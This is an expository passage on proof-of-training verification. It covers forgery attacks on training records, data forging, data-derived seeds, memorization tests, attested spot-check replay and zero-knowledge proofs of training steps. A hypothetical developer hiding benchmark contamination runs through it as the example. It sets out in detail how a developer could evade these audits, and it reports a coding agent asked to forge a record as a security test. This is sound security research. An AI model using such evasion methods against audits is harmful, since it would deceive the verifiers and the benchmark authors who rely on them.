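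Fang and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues let the forger choose the gap between checkpoints, which the verifier is supposed to set. The forger chose 100 steps, and long gaps require a large tolerance. When Fang and colleagues cut both the gap and the tolerance by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, the attack no longer worked.

### Invented checkpoints between real ones

Fang and colleagues then found a forgery that takes less computation, works with any gap between checkpoints, and doesn't alter the data. The forger invents a series of checkpoints, each with weights only slightly different from the last, and declares a learning rate so small that training hardly changes the weights. When a verifier replays the training from one checkpoint, the result is therefore within the tolerance of the next. Inventing a checkpoint takes about one arithmetic operation per weight. Even a verifier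 who replayed every stretch would have accepted the record, because the errors stayed far below the tolerance of 0.008.

Another of their forgeries exploits the verifier's rule of replaying the largest changes. In each epoch, the forger does a little real training with large updates and invents the rest in smaller steps. In the experiments, the verifier replayed the five largest changes per epoch, which were always the five genuine ones.

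This second forgery works only because the verifier doesn't replay the smaller changes. The first one depends on a fixed tolerance, and Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the tolerance to the size of the update instead:

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the change the verifier gets by replaying the step. Suppose g has size 0.005 and g′ has size 0.0001. They differ by at least 0.0049, which is within a fixed tolerance of 0.008 but is 49 times the limit under the new rule with α = 1. Fang and colleagues report that this setting defeated all the attacks known at the time, though a verifier still has to replay an invented step to reject it. The rule also limits the angle between g and g′, so a step fails if the replay changes the weights in too different a direction.

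### Two runs joined together

Fernhill could use a joined record to hide that it trained on the mathematicians' thousand problems. Suppose it trains one model on the clean corpus, and a second on data that includes the problems early on but is all clean after that. Its record shows the first run up to the halfway point and the second run from there to the released weights. The problems don't appear in this record, and every stretch is genuine except the one at the join. If the record has 18 stretches, a verifier who replays one at random has a 1 in 18 chance of picking the false one.

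Replaying the largest weight change would normally reveal where records were joined, because the weights jump there. The forger can hide the jump by spreading it over several invented checkpoints, or by including larger genuine updates elsewhere. Choi and colleagues tested joined records on a language model.

### Looking for what forgeries have in common

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to describe all the plausible forgeries in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, because each new check had been defeated by a new trick. They classify forgeries by what the forger falsifies. Some forgers alter the training program so that it moves towards the stolen weights regardless of the data it reads. A verifier who receives the program only as an executable may not notice. Other forgers invent checkpoints and have no real data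 that would produce them. This works best when privacy rules stop the verifier from seeing the data.

One earlier scheme checked statistical features of the checkpoints to avoid needing the data. It assumed that a forger would have at most about a tenth of the honest trainer's data. Chang and colleagues dropped that assumption, since many training sets are public, and broke the scheme with a slightly modified version of a known attack.

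Their own defence also does not use the training data. The verifier takes a segment of the training record and searches for synthetic examples that would change the weights in the same way. It then trains new models on those examples and tests them on real data. Examples derived from real checkpoints should train better models than examples derived from invented ones. If several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the record that leads to the highest accuracy. In experiments, the method resisted the attacks that had broken earlier schemes.

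This could settle a dispute with a thief, but it would do little to help the mathematicians. Fernhill has no rival claimant, and a contaminated training run is still real training, so its checkpoints would pass. *PoLO* (2025) has a similar limitation. It replaces replay with a chain of watermarks, hidden marks that the developer embeds in the model at each stage of training. Forging a proof takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing an honest one, which would deter a thief but might not deter a developer who wants to protect a benchmark score.

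### Why nobody can prove that these checks are secure

Chang and colleagues assume in their analysis that a forger can't find a way to train the model with less computation, or find data that produces a chosen update with less computation than an update normally takes. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can currently prove assumptions of this kind, and that nobody can therefore formally prove any version of proof-of-learning robust yet.

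Part of the difficulty is that honest replays are noisy. Fang and colleagues proved that for any share of honest steps a verifier wants to accept, there is a tightest tolerance that accepts that share. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the weights, software and hardware. There is also no known way to choose a few steps whose validity would guarantee that the rest are valid.

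The deeper question is whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find a valid training path to them. It doesn't for simple models such as linear regression, because training reaches the same best weights from any starting point. Deep networks can end up with many different final weights. Fang and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 models that differed only in their random choices, and the final weights in each pair were 71.5 apart on average, more than their distance from zero (55.5).

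They also tried to steer a fresh model towards a stolen one with valid updates. They tested every image in the training set, at the start and after 200 epochs, and none moved the model closer to the stolen one, so reordering the images was unlikely to help. When they created synthetic data to do this, getting closer to the stolen weights conflicted with ordinary training. They believe that no method that takes little compute exists today, but that a better understanding of how networks learn could lead to one. In the meantime, they recommend that developers commit to all their data before submitting a record, and timestamp the record.

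### Data forging

In data forging, a developer keeps the real checkpoints and changes only the list of data. To hide problem 412, Fernhill would replace the batch containing it with a clean batch that has almost the same average gradient. If the replay passes, the forged record supports the claim that the same weights came from a dataset without the problem. Thudi and colleagues proved that the probability that such a replacement exists approaches 1 as batches grow. Existing attacks look for one by trying other examples from the training set.

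*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* tests whether the replacements are close enough to pass for rounding noise. The researchers trained four models, with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, on tables, images and film reviews. They replayed each recorded step ten times to measure the honest error, then forged batches and measured the error again. The table gives the honest error as a distance between weights for three common number formats. The last two are 16-bit, and bfloat16 is the less precise of them.

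| Number format | Largest honest error | Error after replacing a whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | up to about 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times larger |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times larger |
| bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times larger |

A verifier who knew the honest error would have rejected all of these. Replacing a single example in a batch was easier, because the other examples stayed the same and made the difference in the average smaller. In float32, the error was then between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the honest error. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the honest error and otherwise about ten times larger. The error was smallest when the model already predicted the example well, since such an example has a small gradient and contributes little to the average.

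Fernhill would have roughly those conditions. Developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16, and a 280-token problem is less than a thousandth of a batch of 491,520 tokens. In a single pass over the corpus, each problem also appears only once, so Fernhill would have to forge one batch per problem, whereas an image model trained for 200 epochs would need 200 forged batches per image. But the largest model in the study had only 5.7 million parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the forgery would work at Fernhill's scale.

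Choosing the tolerance is also harder than it appears from the table. In one test, replaying a record on the same type of chip gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while replaying it on a different type gave 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶ with the software's deterministic mode switched on. A verifier who sets the limit at 10⁻⁸ will reject an honest developer who used a different type of chip, but raising the limit to accept that developer's record makes forgery easier.

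If both sides can replay training bit for bit, the tolerance can be zero, and a forger needs a different batch with exactly the same gradient. The researchers proved that for simple fully connected networks, no such replacement exists for a batch of one example. Larger batches can have infinitely many replacements, but these generally contain invalid images, whose pixel values are fractional or outside the range 0 to 255. The researchers conjecture that finding a valid replacement is computationally infeasible. Text probably poses the same obstacle, since tokens are also discrete. The verifier would still have to replay that particular step to notice a poor replacement.

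### A seed derived from the data

Choi and colleagues set out to make any false dataset conflict with the whole record. Their definition of a proof-of-training-data has two requirements:

Pr[the verifier accepts an honest record] ≥ 1 − p₁

Pr[the verifier rejects a record that names a different dataset] ≥ 1 − p₂

Both p₁ and p₂ must be far below one half. The second requirement must hold against every forger with a feasible amount of computing, including one who uses more computing than the training did.

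Most training programs draw their random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to d_a are the training examples in some initial order, H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Choosing r lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. One public random generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order in which training uses the examples. The verifier can repeat these steps using only the hashes.

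Suppose Fernhill trained on problem 412 and now wants to declare a corpus without it. Leaving out the problem removes one of the inner hashes, which changes the outer hash's input and so produces an unrelated seed. Changing a single bit of one document has the same effect. The new seed gives different starting weights, which don't match the first checkpoint in Fernhill's record, and puts all the other documents in a different order. Swapping one batch for another with a similar gradient no longer helps, because Fernhill would have to account for every batch in the run.

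The seed also prevents the forger from choosing convenient starting weights. Steering the updates with altered data becomes much harder, because the forger has to fix the data before knowing what the weights will be when training reaches each batch. Choi and colleagues note that somebody might create data that steers the weights whatever their values, but nobody currently knows how.

A forger could still try many values of r, or many slightly different corpora, until honest training on one of them produced the released weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would almost certainly fail. The units within a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of ten units has 10! (about 3.6 million) equivalent arrangements, and a layer of 100 has about 10¹⁵⁸. Random starting weights are equally likely to lead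 to any of these arrangements, so the chance of reaching a particular one is negligible. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart. It fails for linear models, and for networks whose training always drives the weights to zero.

Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree, so that the developer can reveal only the data the verifier needs. Fernhill could use its January root for this and take r from a public beacon, so that it could not choose the seed after committing to the corpus.

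### The memorization test

The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, but a forger could still invent the later checkpoints. Rerunning every stretch of training would expose this, but would take as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues found a test that needs less compute, based on the fact that a language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just been trained on.

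They measure this with the loss, L, which is higher when the model predicts a text badly. For an example d and weights W,

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − L(d, W)

The validation set consists of examples from the same corpus that the developer keeps out of training. The seed determines which ones, so the developer can't pick them. The test then looks at how much M rises from one checkpoint to the next:

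ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that before a stretch of training, the average validation loss is 3.22 and the loss on a web page is 3.21, so M is 0.01. After the stretch, the losses are 3.20 and 3.05, so M is 0.15. The jump of 0.14 suggests that the model was trained on the page during that stretch. M usually peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades as training continues.

A jump on a single page could be due to chance, so the verifier samples many pages. To check the order of the data, it counts how many of the pages assigned to a stretch have a larger jump than the median page in the corpus. If the developer had used some other order, about half would, and the chance of seeing 70 or more out of 100 would be about 1 in 25,000. The test can show that a page belongs to a certain stretch, but not its position within that stretch.

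Choi and colleagues saw the pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for a method meant for large training runs. The pattern weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

### Tests on GPT-2

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues used their 18,000-step run, which trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave them 18 stretches of training to check.

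One experiment simulated a joined record by switching to a second training run after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped abruptly at the join. Later checkpoints showed the usual traces of memorization for recent stretches of data from the second run, but none for the stretches before the join. A verifier can see this without replaying any training. This experiment measured memorization on all the training data to make the pattern clear.

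Choi and colleagues forged the interpolated record by training normally up to the fifth checkpoint and then inventing the rest along a straight line to the final weights. They spaced the invented checkpoints so that the validation loss fell exactly as it would in real training, and a verifier who looked only at that curve would have missed the forgery. But the invented checkpoints showed no jump for the data they had supposedly just been trained on, and a sample of 1% of the data was enough to reveal this. A forger could try to produce the jump by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the right data. Choi and colleagues expect that this would move the weights far enough to look suspicious, but they didn't test it.

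A developer can also claim more data than it used, for example to make room for undeclared problems. To detect skipped data, the verifier compares the declared examples with the validation set, which the model never read:

λ = (share of declared examples with a very small jump) / (share of validation examples with a very small jump)

Suppose "very small" means in the lowest 10% for validation examples, and only 1% of the examples the model was trained on fall that low. For an honest stretch, λ is 1%/10%, or 0.1. If the developer skipped half the examples, the share that fall that low rises to 5.5%, halfway between 1% and 10%, and λ becomes 0.55. The skipped fraction can't be larger than λ, apart from sampling error. Choi and colleagues simulated runs that skipped 5%, 50% and 95% of a stretch. With samples of 1% and 20 repetitions, λ consistently separated honest stretches from dishonest ones,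 even when only 5% was skipped. A high value doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, so the verifier would replay the stretch to check.

In the full protocol, the verifier recalculates the seed, compares the starting weights, and runs the memorization tests on every stretch. It also looks for sudden changes in the validation loss or in the distance the weights move. It then replays any suspicious stretches and a few random ones.

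The memorization tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training. For each stretch, the verifier calculates the loss on 1% of the declared examples at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of validation data and of training data from the whole run. These are four calculations on 1% of the data, and each takes about a third as much compute as training on the same amount of data. For a run like Llama 3.1 405B's, the tests would cost between $800,000 and $1.6 million. Replays take additional compute, and replaying just one of GPT-2's 18 stretches would add 5.6% of the compute used for training.

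### Limits of the protocol

Choi and colleagues present their tests as an "opening proposal" and don't claim to have met their own definition. They show that the tests catch the attacks they know of, which is weaker than showing that no feasible attack exists. A forger might combine several attacks so that each hides the signs of another, secretly lower the learning rate for a while to disguise a large change in the weights, or alter the weights too slightly for any test to detect. The memorization tests also can't be used to look for data the developer never declared, and the seed doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance.

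The verifier has to see the training data, weights and code, and Choi and colleagues assume it will keep them secret. Fernhill would be unlikely to give the mathematicians all of this. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could hand over only hashes at first, then supply the full files on a secure computing cluster that both sides trust.

The verifier also needs hardware that can replay parts of the run, which it may be unable to get if the developer uses unusual or very expensive chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then retrain a suspicious stretch itself and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would test those checkpoints in the same way and ask for still closer ones where needed, until the remaining stretches were short enough to replay.

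## Whether spot checks can catch a few inserted test items

A verifier who replays part of a training run can catch an undeclared batch only by picking the step that used it. Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, and Fernhill has altered k steps. If a replay always exposes an altered step, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table gives this chance for three replay rates.

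| Altered steps | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Fernhill will want to alter as few steps as possible, and one may be enough. The mathematicians' thousand problems take up about 280,000 tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining. Each of the 23,852 mid-training steps used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so one step's batch could hold the whole test seven times. Multiple-choice questions are shorter, and Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put 10,000 of them at about half a million tokens in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

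If Fernhill scattered its problems over 1,000 steps, a verifier who replayed 1% of the run would almost certainly find one. But if it put them all in one step, the chance of detection would equal the share of the run replayed, in this case 1%. A 50% chance would require replaying half the run, which for Llama 3.1 405B would cost at least $30 million.

### Adding data to one stretch of training

Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to their GPT-2 training run, which had 18 stretches of 1,000 steps. In the first, tenth or last stretch, they added either 50% more web text from the same source or 5% more data from GitHub, mostly computer code. Their memorization tests on 1% of the declared data showed nothing unusual, because the model had trained on that data.

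The weights moved unusually far in the altered stretch of training, so a verifier would know where to look. When Choi and colleagues replayed that stretch on the declared data alone, the resulting weights were further from the recorded checkpoint than honest reruns were from each other. Replay therefore caught both kinds of addition.

But both additions were large. A stretch contains about 492 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was 25 million tokens, nearly 90 times the size of the mathematicians' test. Fernhill's thousand problems would add 0.06% to a stretch. Choi and colleagues say their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a small number of stretches. If Fernhill added data throughout much of the run, a few randomly chosen stretches would probably include some of it.

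### A record of every step

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses to make frequent checks affordable. Their system replays steps on the developer's own machines while training is under way. An attesting program runs alongside the training code and does the following at each step:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, along with hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
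3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record to get a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it reruns the step.
4. In a rerun, it compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and derives the next key from that one.

Fernhill can't tell in advance which steps the program will rerun, because the choice depends on the result of the step and on a secret inside the program. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, so Fernhill can't rewrite an early step later. The verifier needs the starting weights, the final weights and the chain of records. It can check the chain on a single processor core, without keeping the whole chain in memory.

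Copying billions of weights out of the chips at every step would be slow, so the program records a sketch of them. It multiplies each row of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the results. For example, if a row has three weights, (0.3, 0.6, 0.9), and there is one direction, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), the sketch is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1. Changing any single weight changes the sketch, so to hide a change Fernhill would have to adjust at least two weights together, such as by adding 0.1 to the first and subtracting 0.1 from the third. With 21 directions, it would have to adjust at least 22 weights in the row.

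The sketch at the end of one step has to match the sketch at the start of the next, so Fernhill can't insert an extra step between two records. It would have to declare a clean batch for a recorded step and train on a different one. If it declared the real batch, the mathematicians could find their problems using the rolling hashes in the record, which let a verifier check whether a text was in the declared data (an inclusion query) or absent from it (an exclusion query).

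Liu and Sharma tested the system on GPT-style models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter model on two chips, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory. They measured time and memory over 100 million tokens of training, a small fraction of a full run.

Training Witnesses also measured how often its system caught undeclared changes to the data. The tests swapped, added or removed sequences evenly across the run and replayed 1% of steps. The system almost always caught changes as large as those earlier research had found necessary to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect added sequences in the same test. The measured rates for Training Witnesses almost exactly matched the theoretical ones, so the first column of the table above is a fair guide. However,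 spreading the changes evenly helps the verifier, and someone inserting a benchmark would concentrate them in a few steps.

### One false step

The formal guarantee is weaker than the table. Let N be the number of weights in the model, and g the smallest number that a cheat must change to leave the sketch the same. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, Liu and Sharma prove that a record with k false steps passes with probability at most

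(1 − p × g / N)ᵏ

If p is 1%, g is 22 and the model has a billion weights, the guaranteed chance of catching one false step is about 2 in 10 billion, and the chance is still tiny with 300 false steps. This is the worst case, in which Fernhill changes only 22 weights, in just the right way, and a replay compares only one weight in full. Teaching a model a thousand solutions would presumably change far more than 22 weights.

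Liu and Sharma tried to change the predictions of a 100-million-parameter model on chosen texts while keeping both the sketch and the model's behaviour on the training data the same. The sketch revealed every altered model they report. This is good evidence that replaying a false step will expose it, but the program replays only 1% of steps, so a record with one false step passes 99% of the time.

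A false step can also hide much more than one batch. In the proof, a step counts as false if its result doesn't follow from the declared inputs, however far the weights have moved. Fernhill could stop at step 9,000, train on the test for 1,000 unrecorded steps, and enter the final weights as the result of step 9,001, which would still count as one false step. The verifier sees only a hash of the sketch, which doesn't show the size of the jump. If the system sends records as training proceeds, the verifier might notice the delay, but large runs also pause for innocent reasons. The record can optionally include the model's most likely predictions on each batch, which might reveal a sudden change.

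Fernhill could also restart training until the checks happened to miss its false steps. Liu and Sharma argue that this is impractical because, with 1% of steps checked, it would take 100 full training runs on average. That figure is right only if each run has a 1% chance of passing, which would take about 458 false steps. With one false step, Fernhill would need 1.01 runs on average. The protocol also prevents retries by registering every attempt and treating an abandoned run as a failure, but Fernhill is unlikely to need a retry if it has only a few false steps.

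### Trusting the attesting program

All of this depends on a program that runs on the suspect's own computers. In the proof, Liu and Sharma allow for a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran the right code. For speed, their working system instead relies on an obfuscated program, scrambled so that the person running it can't extract its keys or change what it does. They describe this as an engineering assumption. If Fernhill obtained the keys, it could sign a false record of the whole run.

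The program shares a Python interpreter with the developer's training code, and the training code might tamper with it. To prevent this, the program fingerprints its own functions and checks them at each call. Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort". In their threat model, the developer controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but only with an ordinary user's privileges. Fernhill would also control the operating system and the chips.

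Nobody has done a full professional security audit of the software. Liu and Sharma gave a copy to Kimi K3, a language model working as a coding agent, and asked it to forge a record for a model trained on undeclared data. Kimi K3 had not succeeded after eight hours. A leading developer could use stronger models for much longer, along with human engineers.

The verifier also has to check the size of the training program, because a program can contain data. The system does this by measuring the compiled code. The mathematicians' thousand problems take up only about a megabyte as plain text, so the size limit would have to be tight.

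### How much a few exposures raise a score

A verifier with frequent checkpoints could see a large jump in the weights, so Fernhill would have to keep its addition small, perhaps by showing the model each problem only a few times.

Bordt and colleagues trained models on 7 billion tokens that included multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, then compared the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on similar ones they hadn't seen. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with 30 times as much training data.

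Other evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the model sees the test at the end of training. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the results of models that other researchers had fine-tuned on test sets. They measured how much better each model did on the original questions than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same gap for a clean model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six reasoning benchmarks, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples.

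| Study | Model and training | Copies | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 4 | 5 |
| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters, 7 billion tokens | 4 | 20 |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1.5 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 4 | 1 |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1.5 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 144 | 19 |
| Xiao and Cheng | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 1 | 6 |
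| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 3 | 11 |

More clean data weakens the effect, and larger models again gain more than smaller ones. The one-copy result from fine-tuning is an average over eight models, whose individual results varied widely. A gain of six percentage points could raise Fernhill's score from 850 to 910.

A single copy during pretraining has a smaller effect. In preliminary tests, Bordt and colleagues found that it often changed scores by one or two points, within their margin of error. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in inserted texts. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on three question-answering and common-sense tests. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reanalysed the largest Hubble model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens,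 and found that the effect grew with each increase in the number of copies, from one to 256.

The mathematicians' problems require written solutions, which are harder to memorize than a choice between four answers. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained needed more than ten copies to gain much, though even one copy made them better at predicting the reference solutions. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks also mostly require worked answers, but three copies were enough, probably because the model was larger and was trained on them last. Its score on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 21.7% to 40%.

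The effect of contamination on scores depends on more than the number of copies. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) showed models each benchmark-specific fact 64 times in fine-tuning, 32 times in each of two formats, and their scores rose by only 3 to 11 points. The facts were arbitrary, such as which of four values belonged to a random key, so the models couldn't use anything they already knew. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with contaminated data and one without. Scores on some benchmarks were substantially lower without the contamination, but the model scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems either way. Some of the drops may have come from losing legitimate practice examples, because the developers also removed the benchmarks' training questions.

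Timing can matter as much as repetition. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. It memorized texts inserted in the last quarter more strongly than the same texts spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues trained a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks four times, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued with ordinary data for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared.

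Fernhill would therefore do best to insert the test near the end. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training (to zero for OLMo 2), so a single step at the declared rate changes the weights very little there. Fernhill would need either several such steps or one false step that moves the weights further than the declared rate allows. Most of these experiments spread the copies over many steps, so they don't show how much a model would gain from one batch containing a whole test.

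### Improving the odds

The simplest remedy is to replay more steps. In Training Witnesses this also means copying the optimizer state more often, because the program needs the old state to rerun a step. Liu and Sharma suggest copying it only every few steps and, if the program picks a step in between, replaying from the last copy. If a copy costs γ and replaying one step costs ε, the cheapest share of steps at which to copy is

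r = √(εp / (2γ + εp))

Suppose replaying a step takes as long as a training step, and copying the state takes a tenth as long. At a replay rate of 1%, the program should copy the state about every five steps, and copying and replaying add about 5% to the training time. At 10%, it should copy the state at more than half of all steps, and the two add about 19%. The chance of catching a single false step rises from 1% to 10%.

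Exact reproducibility makes each replay more reliable, but it doesn't make the verifier more likely to pick the right step. It also lets people divide the work, as Donaghy and colleagues propose for OPEN-1B. If 100 volunteers each replayed a random 1% of the steps, they would have a 63% chance of finding a single false step. If they instead divided the steps among themselves, they would check every step, and each volunteer would need about nine days on one H100 chip. They could do this long after training, because OPEN-1B's checkpoints are public. With Training Witnesses, nobody can later replay a step unless the developer has also kept the weights, the optimizer state and the data.

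A verifier can also choose which steps to replay by risk. OLMo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training, so mid-training was about 1.2% of the total. Replaying all of mid-training would take about as much computing as replaying a random 1% of the whole run, but would check every step in the stage where a few exposures matter most. Outsiders can do this for an open model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reran the stage from the released checkpoint and optimizer state with its own documents inserted, and an independent audit confirmed the order of the data.

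For a new test, dates can narrow the search further. If Fernhill timestamped a checkpoint the day before the mathematicians started writing the problems, no earlier training step could have used them. If that checkpoint came a week before the end of a 67-day run, a verifier could replay everything after it with about a tenth of the compute used for training.

For an older test, the verifier knows which text to look for, so it can run a memorization test on the benchmark's solutions at each checkpoint. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that training on even a single batch causes a brief spike in the model's ability to predict that batch. If the model suddenly improved on the thousand problems without improving similarly on comparable new ones, the verifier would know which stretch of training to replay. Testing 19 checkpoints, as in the GPT-2 run, would take about 0.02% of the compute used for training.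 The spike might fade before the next checkpoint. If Fernhill had reworded the problems, it might also be too weak to detect.

Fernhill would know these rules too, so if the verifier always replayed the last 1% of training, Fernhill could insert the test just before that and accept that the model would forget some of it. The verifier should therefore replay late steps more often but give every step some chance of being replayed, and choose the steps only after Fernhill has committed to its record.

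## Zero-knowledge proofs of the training steps

Spot checks leave most of a run unexamined, and a single unexamined step can hide a whole test. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step, and the verifier sees neither the corpus nor the weights. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the claim as three equations:

C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ), M = Train(D)

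M is the model, D is the dataset, and Com is a commitment, while r and ρ are the random numbers that hide the committed contents. The developer proves that it knows values that satisfy all three conditions. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), the verifier receives the two commitments, the proof, and a description of the training algorithm that includes the architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

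Fernhill would use its January root as C_D and a commitment to its released weights as C_M. The proof has to show that each training step started from the weights the previous step produced and took its batch from the committed corpus, so Fernhill can't use a batch from elsewhere. Combined with an exclusion proof, this would show that no step used an exact copy of problem 412.

### Turning a training step into whole numbers

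Proof systems calculate in a finite field, meaning they use the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and do all arithmetic modulo p, for some prime p. Weights and gradients are fractions, so the developer multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds. With a scale factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.523 becomes 523 and an input of 1.2 becomes 1,200. Their product, 627,600, is scaled by a million, so the developer has to divide it by 1,000 and round to 628 to return to the original scale.

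Rounding is awkward in a finite field, which allows only exact arithmetic. The developer therefore supplies the rounded answer b and a remainder r, and proves that they fit. For a number a divided by c, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* uses the constraint

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

Here both sides equal 1,256,200, with b = 628 and r = 200. Without the limits on r, Fernhill could claim that b was 600 and r was 56,200, which also satisfies the equation. But proving that a number lies within limits takes extra work, and a training step rounds a huge number of times.

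The developer also has to prove that no value has grown too large. For example, 3 and 100 are the same number modulo 97, so a dishonest developer could choose values that wrap around and make a false equation hold. Melissaris and colleagues found soundness gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference, and they add size checks to prevent this.

Training needs finer rounding than running a finished model does. Suppose a gradient is 0.04 and the learning rate is 0.01. The weight should move by 0.0004, but with a scale factor of 1,000 this rounds to zero and the weight never changes. A larger scale factor prevents this but makes proving slower. In the ZkAudit system from *Trustless Audits*, each doubling of the scale factor nearly doubled the time to prove a step for an image model. Rounding divisions down instead of to the nearest number also made three models 10 to 11 percentage points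 less accurate on ImageNet, a standard image collection.

### Proving a sum without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. Suppose Fernhill claims that

(3, 1, 4, 2) · (2, 5, 1, 4) = 23

Each training step of a large model needs trillions of multiplications, too many for a verifier to check individually. The sum-check protocol lets the verifier do a check at a single random point instead, as a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains.

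Fernhill gives each position in the lists a two-digit address (00, 01, 10 or 11) and writes a formula for each list. The formulas A(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y and B(x, y) = 2 − x + 3y give the right entries at all four addresses. For example, A(1, 0) is 4, the third entry of the first list. Fernhill now has to show that A × B, added up over the four addresses, equals 23. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

1. Fernhill adds the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, keeps x as a variable, and sends p(x) = 11 + 3x − 2x². The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 11 + 12 = 23.
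2. The verifier picks a random x, say 3, and calculates p(3) = 2. Fernhill now has to show that A(3, y) × B(3, y) adds up to 2 over y = 0 and y = 1.
3. Fernhill sends q(y) = −6 + 20y − 6y². The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = −6 + 8 = 2.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 2, and calculates q(2) = 10. It then checks that A(3, 2) × B(3, 2) = 2 × 5 = 10.

If Fernhill claimed 24 instead, it would have to send a false p, such as 11 + 4x − 2x². Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false p differs from the true one at the verifier's random x with probability at least 95/97. Fernhill must then defend a false claim in the next round (p(3) = 5 instead of 2). Real systems use much larger primes. The prime in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is close to 2²⁵⁴, which makes it practically impossible to avoid detection by luck.

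The number of rounds grows slowly. A sum of a million products takes 20 rounds, because 20 binary digits are enough to give each product an address. The same method can prove a whole matrix product C = AB at once. The verifier picks a random row address u and column address v, and Fernhill proves that

C(u, v) = Σ A(u, w) × B(w, v), summed over all w

In the last step the verifier needs A(3, 2) and B(3, 2). Fernhill doesn't want to reveal the lists, so it uses a polynomial commitment, which fixes a formula in advance and lets Fernhill prove its value at any one point. Further masking keeps p and q from leaking information. Fernhill can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of its own earlier messages, since it can't control the hash values. This lets anyone check the finished proof later.

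### Activations, gradients and softmax

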